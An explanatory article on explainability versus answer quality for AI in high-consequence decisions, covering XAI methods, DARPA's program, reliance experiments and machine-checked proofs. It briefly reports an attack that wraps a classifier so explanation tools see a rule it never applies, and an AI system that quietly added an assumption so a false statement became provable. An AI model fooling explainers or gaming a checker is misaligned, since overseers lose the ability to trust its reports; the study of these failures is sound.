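# Explainability versus answer quality as requirements for AI in high-consequence decisions

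## What it means to require an explanation or a good answer

People who use artificial intelligence (AI) for serious decisions can require two different things of it, explainability and answer quality. Explainability is the degree to which a person can learn why a system produced a given output. Answer quality is how well an output answers the user's question, that is, whether it is correct, relevant, consistent when the question is repeated, and accurate about its uncertainty. Both matter most in high-consequence decisions, where errors can kill people, take away their liberty or livelihood, or damage national security. Examples include an army's choice of targets and a court's decision about whom to hold before trial. The operator is the person who uses the output to decide or act, such as an artillery officer, a radiologist or a judge.

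An AI system can be right for reasons nobody can reconstruct, or show all its working and still be wrong. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US government's measurement institute, NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) distinguish decision accuracy, which is whether the system's judgment is correct, from explanation accuracy, which is whether the explanation truly describes how the system reached that judgment. They add that researchers already had standard measures for decision accuracy but were still working out how to measure explanation accuracy.

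### What counts as an explanation

Demands for explanation are common and mostly vague. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, cite a survey in which 73 of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines included transparency, and they complain that each document defines the term loosely and in its own way. At least four different things are called explanations.

An interpretable model is one simple enough that a person can follow its whole calculation. Think of a card that gives two points for one symptom and one point for another, and refers anyone with more than four points to a specialist. Nobody has to write a separate explanation of the card, because the card is the explanation. Phillips and colleagues put decision trees and regression models in this class. The opposite is a black-box model, whose calculation is too large or opaque for a person to follow, as with a neural network of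 several billion numbers. (Researchers dispute whether a model that people can follow must also be less accurate.)

For a black box, engineers usually settle for a post-hoc explanation, an account of an output that a separate method, or the model itself, produces afterward. LIME, a widely used method, explains a single case by making many slightly altered copies of it, for example by blacking out different patches of a photograph. It runs the copies through the black box and records how the output changes. Then it fits a small, readable model to those results and reports which features or patches mattered most. Other methods color each pixel by its contribution to the result, or look for a counterfactual, the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "If the applicant's income had been $3,000 higher, the bank would have approved the loan."

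All of these are reconstructions and can be wrong. A faithful explanation describes what actually produced the output. One test is to delete the pixels that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the model's score falls. If the score barely changes, it did not depend much on those pixels. Someone can also make an explanation unfaithful on purpose. Phillips and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers wrapped a classifier in a second layer that treats real cases one way and slightly altered copies another. A method like LIME, which learns from the altered copies, then describes a rule that the system does not apply to anyone. People's explanations of their own judgments are also largely unreliable, according to a review of the psychology in the same report.

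A general account of a model's behavior covers all its outputs instead of one. For example, a chart might show how predicted risk changes with age, averaged over the other inputs. Such an account is useful for learning what a model tends to do, but it is weak evidence about why the model gave a particular odd output.

Traceability is the ability to use records to reconstruct the data, design choices and steps behind a system and its outputs. With good records, an investigator can learn which image came in at 14:02, which version of the software processed it, what data the developers trained that version on, and who approved the result. She may still not know why the network gave that image a high score.

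### Who needs which, and when

The draft standard that Winfield and colleagues describe comes from the engineers' association IEEE, which has since ratified it, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023). Its drafters gave up on a single rating for transparency and wrote a separate scale from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with their expert witnesses. Every level is a property that an assessor can find present or absent. The table below applies the same idea to the people involved in or affected by high-consequence decisions.

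| Person | What this person needs | When |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Explanations of single errors, a general account of the model's behavior, full records of the training data | While building the system, and after each failure |
| Operator | The system's current state, confidence and limits; a short explanation of the output if there is time to read it | Before the decision in slow work; in training and later review in fast work |
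| Supervisor, who approves the system and answers for its use | Test results, a general account of behavior, traceability of data and design | Before approval, and again after each update |
| Affected person | Notice that a machine took part, and a reason for this particular outcome | At the decision, early enough to contest it |
| Accident investigator | A time-stamped record of inputs, outputs and human actions, ideally with the system's internal steps | After the harm, from logs that engineers set up beforehand |

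The operator's row is awkward because most discussion of explainable AI has operators in mind. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), by a National Academies committee that studied military uses, distinguishes explanations, which describe the reasoning behind a past output, from a live display of what the system is doing and how confident it is. People under high workload generally cannot absorb a long explanation. The committee expected that in fast-moving operations, operators would decide mainly from the live display, and explanations would mostly help them understand the system better next time. Some researchers go further and argue that in combat even the display is too much to take in, so all of this information must come from briefings and after-action reviews. The question was unsettled when the committee wrote. A very short explanation can still work under time pressure, however. Phillips and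 colleagues give the example of the US weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which works better because it leaves out why forecasters expect a tornado.

Supervisors mostly need documents. At the lowest level of the IEEE scale, a certifier sees documents showing how the manufacturer tested the system. Higher levels may add the source code, the materials to repeat the tests, and the origin of the training data. For investigators, Winfield and colleagues propose a record modeled on the aircraft flight recorder. Someone has to install the recorder before a crash, so this need is the easiest in the table to forget.

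The standard serves affected people least well because none of its five groups is specifically for someone a system has judged, such as a refused loan applicant. The closest groups are bystanders, who are entitled to know that they are dealing with a machine, and the lawyers who may later take up the case. A counterfactual, which describes what would have changed the decision, suits the affected person better than an explanation of how the model works. It also lets the institution keep the model's workings secret, which is partly why institutions favor it.

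### What makes an answer good

The usual evidence of answer quality is accuracy on a test set. Evaluators collect cases with known correct answers, called the ground truth, and count how often the system's output matches them. Armed forces use the term "test and evaluation" for the wider activity of measuring a system's performance before and during use. A test score measures accuracy only on the test cases, and how well it predicts accuracy on new cases depends on several other factors.

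Relevance is one requirement of a good answer. Winfield and colleagues repeat two questions that engineers have long asked: "is this system right?" and "is this the right system?" An officer who needs to know whether a truck is carrying soldiers can't learn that from a model that only recognizes trucks, however accurate it becomes.

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 70% of the outputs it marks "70% sure" are correct. Calibration helps the operator judge how much to rely on a particular answer, but it isn't sufficient. In a town where it rains on one day in five, a forecaster could announce a 20% chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated over the year, but the forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

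Answer quality also includes performance when conditions change. Developers who trained and tested a detector on desert images know little about how it will do in snow. Phillips and colleagues ask that a system operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when its confidence is high enough. In their example, a program that identifies birds should return no species for a photograph of an apple, and should report that the picture is too poor if the bird is blurred. They list this requirement under explainability, though declining to answer is a matter of answer quality. They also found little work on how to build or test systems that meet it. The program's confidence may itself be unreliable, because nothing guarantees that an unfamiliar image will get a low score.

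### A detector that is 95% accurate

These measures can differ widely. For example, suppose a detector finds 95% of targets and correctly clears 95% of everything else. An army runs it over 10,000 objects, of which 100 are targets.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other objects | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The detector raises 590 alarms and 95 of them are right, which is 16%. It is still "95% accurate" in the ordinary sense, because it classifies 9,500 of 10,000 objects correctly. (A detector with its wires cut, which never raised an alarm, would score 99%.)

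The two figures answer different questions. The 95% is the chance of an alarm given a target. The operator looking at an alarm wants the chance of a target given the alarm, and that depends on how common targets are. If *p* is the share of targets among the objects, *s* the share of targets found and *c* the share of other objects cleared, then the share of alarms that are right is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)).

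When *p* is one half, as in a test set with equal numbers of targets and other objects, the formula gives 95%. So a manufacturer can truthfully report that 95% of alarms were right in testing, even though five out of six alarms from the same machine will be wrong in the field. If targets in the field become ten times rarer, the share of correct alarms drops below 2%, with no change to the detector. For nine in ten alarms to be correct among the original 10,000 objects, engineers would have to cut the false alarms from 495 to about 10.

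The detector is excellent for a different question, which is whether an object it clears can be ignored. Of the 9,410 objects it clears, 9,405 are harmless, so its clearances are correct 99.95% of the time.

When the operator clicks on an alarm, an explanation might highlight a long thin shape, because the detector responds to gun barrels. The highlight falls on the barrel of a real gun or, in a false alarm, on a drainpipe, and it is a faithful explanation in both cases. It helps her if the image is sharp enough for her to recognize a drainpipe once she looks at the right spot. An operator who threw out nine in ten false alarms and kept every real target would be left with about 145 alarms, two thirds of them correct. If the image is too coarse, the highlights look much the same for the 95 correct alarms and the 495 false ones. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the system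 when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, but a convincing picture can also lead her into overreliance, following it when it is wrong. The developer is in a better position, because he can see from forty highlighted drainpipes exactly which images to add to the training data.

The detector's alarms are usually wrong mainly because targets are rare. That is a fact about the terrain, so no explanation of the detector contains it. An operator could follow every step of an interpretable model's arithmetic without learning how rare targets are.

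### Checking the answer itself

Sometimes a person can check an answer directly, without an explanation or a track record. Anyone can check the claim that 8,633 is 89 times 97 by multiplying the two numbers, whether the factors came from a mathematician, a computer or a lucky guess.

Machine-checked proof extends this to much harder questions. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude, in a project with its partner Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The project began with fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of random inputs and check for crashes, but that cover only a sample of the possible inputs. The researchers restated what each test looks for as a mathematical property of the compiled program, and Claude wrote proofs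 that the property holds for every input up to a fixed size. The core of Rocq, a proof-checking program, then verified each step. People can therefore accept the result without trusting Claude or understanding how it found the proofs.

The result is narrow, and the researchers stated its limits explicitly. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs and inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a machine with a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Within that model, the programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. The libraries may have other bugs.

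*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much reading such a check saves. It describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people must take on trust. Those lines state what the code should do and describe how the processor behaves. People therefore have one line to inspect for every 250 that a machine checks. They still need to understand the lines they inspect, but they don't need to follow the proof.

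*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written for a company that does formal verification, describes two things a proof checker cannot establish: whether the mathematical model matches the real program, and whether the stated property is what anyone wanted. In an example it takes from a recent benchmark, researchers gave an AI system a deliberately false algebra statement to translate into formal language: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. (The right value is 45.) The system quietly declared *x* to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything can be proved from an impossible premise, so the false statement became provable. In another benchmark the paper cites, leading models' formal descriptions of real software scored near 100% on grammar but about 46% on agreement with the actual code. This weakness seems to be general. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026),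 a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translations from plain language into formal requirements are usually well-formed but often wrong in meaning, and it warns of false assurance.

Even in software, where answers are easiest to check, many faults go undetected because nobody wrote down the rule they break. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that these logic bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. A payment program, for example, can send money to the wrong account without crashing.

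The software check is possible only when someone can state the question exactly, everything that bears on the answer is inside the computer, and the check comes before anyone acts. Most high-consequence decisions do not meet these conditions. A proof about a detector cannot establish whether a truck is carrying soldiers, because that is a fact about the truck. A judge who holds a defendant until trial never learns whether he would have returned on his own. An intelligence estimate about another government's plans may take years to be proved right or wrong, if it ever clearly is. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a guide to arguing that a system is safe enough to use, treats formal proof as only one kind of evidence and includes structured expert judgment for cases where the data are incomplete.

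Medicine and war offer partial checks on an answer. A biopsy can often settle whether a shadow on a scan is cancer, whatever drew the doctor's attention to it, though at some cost and risk to the patient. An army may be able to send a drone for a closer look. Such checks change what counts as a good enough answer. If every alarm gets a second look, the detector in the example is very useful, because it narrows 10,000 objects to 590 and misses only five targets. If every alarm leads straight to a strike, the army hits 495 wrong objects along with 95 targets.

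## DARPA's attempt to get accuracy and explanation together

The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a program from 2017 to 2021 to make AI systems explainable without making them less accurate. Gunning (2016), then the program's manager, presented the plan to potential participants in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* and expected each team to cost $800,000 to $2 million a year. DARPA funded 11 teams to build explainable systems and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation.

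Gunning's presentation included a graph that plotted the prediction accuracy of common machine learning methods against their explainability. Accuracy fell as explainability rose, from deep learning (neural networks with many layers), the most accurate method, to decision trees, the most explainable. The program aimed to make methods more explainable without making them less accurate.

The graph was not based on data, and Gunning marked it "notional". Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, wrote only that there "seems to be an inherent tension" between performance and explainability. The graph was still notional in slides Matt Turek of DARPA presented in July 2021. A trade-off is plausible for photographs, since nobody can write a short list of rules about pixels that recognizes a truck. It is less obvious for tables of facts about people, and researchers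 have since measured it on risk scores for courts.

### Three ways to explain a model

DARPA sorted the teams' methods into three strategies. One of them, deep explanation, means changing a neural network so that people can name its parts. A team led by the defense contractor Raytheon BBN matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. Their system could then turn the network's activity into a sentence like "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars."

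Another strategy was to use an interpretable model instead. Gunning and Aha's examples include Bayesian rule lists, which are ordered if-then rules that a program learns from data. Each rule comes with a probability, and the learning method favors short lists. The operator reads down the list to the first rule that fits the case, and that rule gives the answer.

Model induction approximates a black box from outside without changing it, as LIME does. In AFCEA's *AI, Please Explain Yourself*, Gunning described another version, in which engineers train a decision tree alongside a complex network and use the tree to explain what the network is doing. He conceded that such a model may not match the exact algorithm in the black box.

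Gunning also gave an example of why anyone would want to look inside an accurate system. Researchers had trained a network to tell wolves from huskies, and when they highlighted the parts of each picture it relied on, they found that it was detecting snow, which appeared in all the wolf photographs and none of the husky photographs. The network would have scored highly on a test set with the same pattern.

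### The analyst and the drone operator

DARPA set two kinds of test problem. In one, an intelligence analyst works with a program that searches large collections of video, images and text, and flags items such as two trucks being loaded. The analyst decides which items to report, which to investigate further and which to discard as false alarms. In the other, an operator sends a simulated drone on a mission and reviews the mission afterward. The system explains its major decisions, such as why it turned around, and the operator decides which tasks to give it next time.

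Teams could choose their own problems within these two areas for the first 18 months, and many chose tasks that were easy to run and score. Charles River Analytics worked on pedestrian detection and an Atari game. The University of Texas at Dallas used cooking videos. These tasks are reasonable for comparing explanations, but their results are weak evidence of how a tired officer would use an explanation when lives depend on the decision.

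The evaluation plan was better than most. Gunning and Aha insisted on judging explanations by how much they help people, although an automatic score would have been more convenient. The Naval Research Laboratory, the program's independent evaluator, prepared a framework that separated whether users liked an explanation from whether they understood the system, trusted it in the right cases and did the task better. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a 2019 literature review, likewise treats people's performance in actual use as a measure of success. Such testing is still uncommon, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory reports that researchers often don't test explainable AI on people.

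The plan also called for four conditions: the new system with full explanations, with partial ones, and with none, plus an ordinary black box. Comparing the new system with and without explanations shows what the explanations contribute. Comparing it without explanations to the black box shows whether making it explainable reduced performance. None of the four conditions used a simple interpretable model, so the design could not show whether one would have been good enough.

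### What the user studies found

About 12,700 people took part in the program's studies, according to Turek. About 10,800 of them worked unsupervised, for example through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video.

Users preferred systems that explained their decisions over systems that gave only decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for the help to matter. They helped more when the AI was wrong and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. However, the effort of interpreting them could worsen performance. Turek lists these findings without saying how large the effects were.

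The findings about errors and mental effort are in tension. An operator who follows a correct output will be right with or without an explanation, so explanations mainly help by letting her catch errors. But she doesn't know beforehand which outputs are wrong, so she has to read explanations for the correct ones too. Reading explanations for all 590 alarms from the detector in the earlier example would take nearly five hours at half a minute each. Later experiments on reliance have examined more closely whether people catch the errors.

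Letting users correct a system increased trust more than explanations alone did. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, built self-driving software that accepted advice from people as written rules, and Turek reports that the advice improved safety and trust.

### An explanation method that improved accuracy

In one project, an explanation method made a network's answers more accurate without anyone reading the explanations. Networks that sort pictures into very similar classes often have the right answer among their top few guesses but not in first place. On a standard set of dog photographs, one network's first guess was right 86.9% of the time, and its top five included the right breed 98.9% of the time. *Guided Zoom* (Bargal, Zunino and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to pick the right answer from the top guesses more often.

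The researchers started with training photographs that the network had classified correctly. They used an explanation method to find the patch of each picture that contributed most to the correct classification, such as a bird's head. They then blacked out that patch and looked for the next most important one, doing this twice. Finally, they trained a second network to recognize the classes from these patches alone.

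For a new photograph, Guided Zoom finds the patches that support each of the first network's top three or five guesses. The second network scores how well those patches fit the guessed class. Guided Zoom then combines these scores with the first network's own to choose the final answer, giving less weight to the less important patches.

On photographs of 100 aircraft variants, accuracy rose from 87.5% to 88.9% in Turek's account and to 89.1% in the published paper. The published figure amounts to about one-eighth fewer errors. The gain was half as large when the researchers started from a stronger network, which went from 89.9% to 90.7%. On birds, accuracy rose from 82.3% to as much as 85.4%.

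Bargal and colleagues describe this as making sure the model has "the right reasons" for its prediction. But the method only checks that the reasons resemble those behind earlier correct answers. If the second network had learned from the wolf photographs, it could have accepted a patch of snow as good evidence of a wolf.

### Radiologists who could predict the algorithm

Turek also reported that radiologists could predict an algorithm's diagnosis of pneumothorax better than they could diagnose the condition themselves. Pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, is a common battlefield injury. Folke, Yang and colleagues ran the study, *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (2021), with seven radiology residents and one medical student.

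The explanations for each X-ray included four training images: a correct alarm, a correct all-clear, a false alarm and a miss. A program chose them by sampling 10,000 such sets and looking for one that could, on its own, train a copy of the algorithm's final decision step to reach the algorithm's verdict on the new X-ray. Participants also saw heat maps of what the algorithm had detected.

On average, participants correctly predicted the algorithm's diagnosis in 6 of 8 cases, compared with the 4 expected from guessing. Their own diagnoses were less reliable. On a scale from 0 (certainly absent) to 100 (certainly present), they rated X-rays with the condition only about 21 points higher than X-rays without it.

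The comparison is less impressive than it sounds. The algorithm was about 90% accurate in general, but the researchers chose X-rays so that it was wrong on half of them, and those images may well be hard for doctors too. Participants also saw the algorithm's heat map before making their prediction. The map shows the probability of pneumothorax at each pixel, and the algorithm calculates its diagnosis from those probabilities, so participants could partly read the diagnosis from the map.

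Folke and colleagues then showed participants the algorithm's verdicts and asked whether they would certify it for similar images. Participants said yes in 46 of the 64 cases where it was right, and in 25 of the 64 where it was wrong. In 16 of those 25, they gave their agreement with the algorithm as a reason. An explanation of the algorithm is unlikely to help a doctor who has misread the X-ray in the same way the algorithm did. The researchers interpret the overall pattern as appropriate trust, but no group worked without explanations, so the study can't show that the explanations produced it.

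### Agents with nothing to explain

The Charles River team was unusually open about what went wrong. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent, a program that chooses its own actions, that the team trained to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent learned by trial and error with points as the reward, a method called reinforcement learning. It played about as well as a person and dodged down side paths just before enemies reached it.

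The team wanted counterfactual explanations, for example, that the agent went west to avoid an enemy and would otherwise have kept going. To get them, they changed one thing in the game at a time and watched what the agent did, but its reactions made no sense. After a lot of debugging, they began to suspect that the problem was in the agent rather than their explanation software. When they removed enemies, which should have made the game easier, the agent's score plummeted.

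The agent had memorized good moves for the situations it usually met but had no general rule for choosing between them. The researchers compare the agent to an actor who storms out of a room because it's in the script. A faithful explanation of a move would be that the agent had learned to make it in that situation, which doesn't help anyone predict what the agent will do in a different one.

Still, trying to explain the agent exposed a weakness that its high scores had hidden. More varied training reduces it, though the choice of learning algorithm matters too. The team trained agents on 10,000 variants of CoinRun, a game with many different levels. Agents trained with the type of algorithm they had used for Amidar then coped with 80% of new variants, and agents trained with another type coped with 90%.

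Even for a better agent, someone has to decide which counterfactual to show, because many changes could have altered the same action. Druce and colleagues borrow an example from philosophy in which a gardener forgets to water the flowers and they die. The flowers would have lived if the gardener had watered them, but also if the Queen of England had. People want to hear about the gardener, but the team knew of no general way to automate that choice.

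The team's user studies moved to StarCraft II, a strategy game about commanding armies. Their first scenario was too complicated for people without AI expertise to learn how the agent behaved in the hour or so they had. For the final study, the team built a smaller battle in which participants could choose when to let the AI help. They planted faults in the AI so that it did badly in about a third of the attacks. One version failed whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers.

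After seeing explanations, participants understood the AI better and scored higher. The researchers found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations. Many participants learned to position their own soldiers to draw enemies out of the corner where the AI failed. This is a good example of appropriate reliance, but the planted faults, unlike the Amidar agent's failures, followed neat rules that an explanation could reveal.

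Wrong ideas about the AI were also hard to correct. Some participants gave up on it after a few failures. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because a human would never fail that way. Participants often described the AI as if it were a person, for instance by saying it was scared of big enemies. The researchers had to walk participants through the explanations, asking them to read each one aloud and say what it meant.

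Druce and colleagues suggest that a simpler, more consistent AI may make a better teammate than a more capable but complicated one. DARPA's graph does not show this possibility because its vertical axis measures only the machine's performance.

### Debriefing procedures and RELAX

Oregon State University's team also found that explanations were not enough by themselves. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) describes their experiment with 124 people and an agent playing a simplified strategy game. Some participants saw heat maps of which parts of the game most influenced the agent, some saw bar charts of the future score it predicted, and others saw both or neither. No combination clearly worked best.

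The team suspected that the agent was hard to understand because it had no coherent model of the game, so they built an agent that had one. This helped, but participants still spent much of their energy working out how to study the agent, so the researchers gave them a procedure called After-Action Review for AI. The researchers adapted it from the reviews soldiers hold after an exercise to compare what they expected with what happened and discuss why.

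Charles River Analytics continued its work in RELAX (Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Explainability), under a $1.8 million contract from the Air Force Research Laboratory. The US Navy is paying for a related $3 million project at the company. The company's *New AI framework aims to bring explainability to autonomous decision-making* describes RELAX's "explanation dictionary" of concepts that operators already know. The system learns how those concepts relate to the AI's decisions, then shows which ones mattered and what the AI predicts will happen next. RELAX is "adaptive" in that it would give a general and an AI specialist different explanations.

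The user-study results that the press has credited to RELAX come from an earlier project. JED's *FTCN Replay* (2025) reported that users understood the AI more accurately, used it more effectively and trusted it more, and that all three benefits were statistically significant. JED was summarizing an interview with Druce on the podcast From the Crows' Nest, where he said the results came from "a former project", apparently the StarCraft work for DARPA. He gave no user-study results for RELAX. The increase in trust is hard to interpret because the team had built the earlier project's AI to fail regularly, and more trust is an improvement only if people trust the AI in the situations where it works.

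In the interview, Druce argued that commanders need explanations most when an AI proposes something new. His example was a move in the board game Go that baffled experts and helped a Google DeepMind program beat a human player. The move was good whether or not anyone understood it, and the program could play millions of practice games to learn what worked. Military planners can run simulations, but they have far less evidence that a plan that succeeds in simulation will succeed in a real battle. An explanation can help them spot a bad assumption in the plan, but it can't show that the plan will work.

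## Experiments on whether explanations improve operators' decisions

An accurate AI does not guarantee accurate decisions, because an operator can reject a correct output or accept a wrong one. For a yes-or-no question, where rejecting a wrong output means giving the right answer, the accuracy of the final decisions is

*a*·*f*₁ + (1 − *a*)(1 − *f*₀).

Here *a* is the AI's accuracy, *f*₁ is the share of its correct outputs that the operator follows, and *f*₀ is the share of its wrong outputs that she follows. Of all outputs, *a*·*f*₁ is the share that are correct and that she follows, and (1 − *a*)(1 − *f*₀) is the share that are wrong and that she rejects. The table shows two invented cases.

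| | More accurate AI | Less accurate AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI's own accuracy (*a*) | 90% | 85% |
| Correct outputs followed (*f*₁) | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong outputs followed (*f*₀) | 90% | 40% |
| Accuracy of the final decisions | 86.5% | 89.8% |

The operator with the less accurate AI makes better decisions because she catches 60% of its errors instead of 10%. The operator with the more accurate AI would have made better decisions by accepting every output.

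An operator improves on the AI's accuracy only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. In 1,000 cases with the 90% accurate AI, an operator who follows 95% of correct outputs introduces 45 errors, so she must correct at least 46 of the AI's 100 errors. If the AI were 99% accurate, she would introduce about 50 errors and have only 10 to correct, so she would lower the accuracy even if she corrected all 10.

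An explanation can help by raising *f*₁ or lowering *f*₀. It can also raise accuracy just by making the operator more trusting. Suppose an explanation raises both rates by five percentage points for the 90% accurate AI in the table. Final accuracy rises from 86.5% to 90.5%, although the operator is no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Researchers therefore have to report the two rates separately to show whether explanations improved operators' judgment.

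### How people use an AI's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own judgment. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026), a philosopher's review of the case for explainability, describes an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues on risky financial choices. Participants followed advice because it came from an AI, even when it contradicted both the information they had and their own assessment.

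People also make the opposite mistake, as the best-known experiment on professionals shows. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to each judge the math ability of 44 job applicants. He knew the applicants' actual ability from an international skills test. Some recruiters had no AI. The others had one that was 75% accurate, 85% accurate or perfect, and he told them how accurate theirs was.

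Recruiters in the experiment got about 72% of decisions right alone, 75% with the weaker AI and 74% with the better one, with no significant difference in accuracy. They did better with the weaker AI only on a ten-point score that also counted how confident they were, and that result was on the edge of statistical significance. Even so, people often cite the experiment as proof that recruiters did worse with the better AI.

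The effect on effort was clearer. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer on each applicant than those working alone, who took about 20 seconds. Recruiters with the better AI took no longer than those working alone. Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which checking takes effort, so people check only when they are still unsure enough after seeing the AI's recommendation.

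But the recruiters with the better AI would have scored 85% by copying it. In *Human-AI collaboration*, a critique of the experiment, Collins (2024) points out that their interventions lowered their accuracy by about ten points, and he argues for removing people from such simple prediction tasks. Results from the group with the perfect AI support his argument. Their accuracy should have equaled *f*₁, the share of outputs they followed, so their score of about 85% implies that they rejected about 15% of the outputs of an AI they knew to be almost always correct. Collins also doubts that the difference between the two imperfect AIs would replicate. Dell'Acqua's instructions described them in different words as well as different numbers, so it is unclear what the recruiters were reacting to.

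Telling people how accurate a system is may not change their behavior much. In an experiment by Yin and colleagues that Buijsman describes, people told that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, compared with 75% for people told it was 60% accurate. Seeing the model succeed or fail had a somewhat larger effect.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Showing people the AI's explanations or confidence levels made no significant difference.

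The results did depend on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. One of the pooled experiments used the same interface and a 73% accurate AI for several tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which is less than the AI alone. They identified birds 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which is more than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This weakens the case for using human review as a safeguard where the AI is better at the task.

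### Highlighting what mattered to the model

The most common explanations in these experiments show which features most influenced an output. Buijsman lists four studies from 2020 to 2023 in which such displays, or counterfactuals, did little or nothing to improve reliance and performance. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) also concludes from earlier experiments that feature displays rarely help people use an AI appropriately.

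An experiment on hotel reviews is a partial exception. Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people online to judge whether each of 16 reviews was genuine. Participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. For half of them, LIME also highlighted the words that had influenced the AI.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
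|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Switched to correct advice after a wrong answer | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Kept a correct answer against wrong advice | 71.9% | 69.5% |

The AI was 86% accurate on the full collection of reviews, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews in the experiment so that it was right on exactly half of them. Copying its answers would therefore have given 50% accuracy. Buijsman cites the left-hand column as a case of an 86% accurate AI that failed to help because people ignored it, but the experiment can't show that people ignored good advice.

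This experiment is better evidence about explanations. When an AI is right half the time, following it more often indiscriminately gains nothing, so any improvement has to come from following it when it is right. Participants with highlights switched to correct advice more often and were not significantly worse at resisting wrong advice. But the gain was small. The difference in switching only just reached significance, and final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

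### Making the answer easy to check

The clearest success came in five online studies with 731 people, reported by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Participants had to identify which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the route to it highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

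In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In large mazes, with 50 squares to a side, people who saw the route accepted wrong suggestions less often, and accuracy improved. A written version of the route ("left, up, right, up...") was no better than no explanation. When the researchers colored the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion.

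The researchers attribute these results to how much effort checking takes. A person can solve the maze herself, check the AI's route or just accept the exit it suggests. A small maze is easy to solve, so the route saves little work. Following a long list of directions is about as tedious as solving the maze. Only a highlighted route in a large maze makes checking much easier than solving. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one. On this account, many earlier experiments found no benefit because checking the explanation took as much effort as doing the task.

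The researchers simulated the AI and no model solved these mazes, so the route could serve only as evidence for the answer, not as a description of how a system had reached it. The researchers still call it an explanation because the choice of exit follows logically from it. Fok and Weld conclude more generally that explanations help when they let people verify the answer. Buijsman cites work by de Jong and colleagues (2025) in which explanations designed to make checking easier also reduced overreliance and improved performance.

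The mazes were a favorable case because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw, whereas the highlighted drainpipes in the detector example had none.

Designers can also make people think before they accept an output, for example by making them wait for the AI's explanation. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested such measures on 199 people and found that they reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but did not eliminate it. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the measures made people follow correct outputs less often. Participants in the 2021 study performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to which design to buy.

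### Explanations from language models

A language model can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

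Experiments from 2026 mostly found that explanations did not help people tell good AI advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, which is not a significant difference. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance largely when the prediction was wrong, and decisions did not become more accurate.

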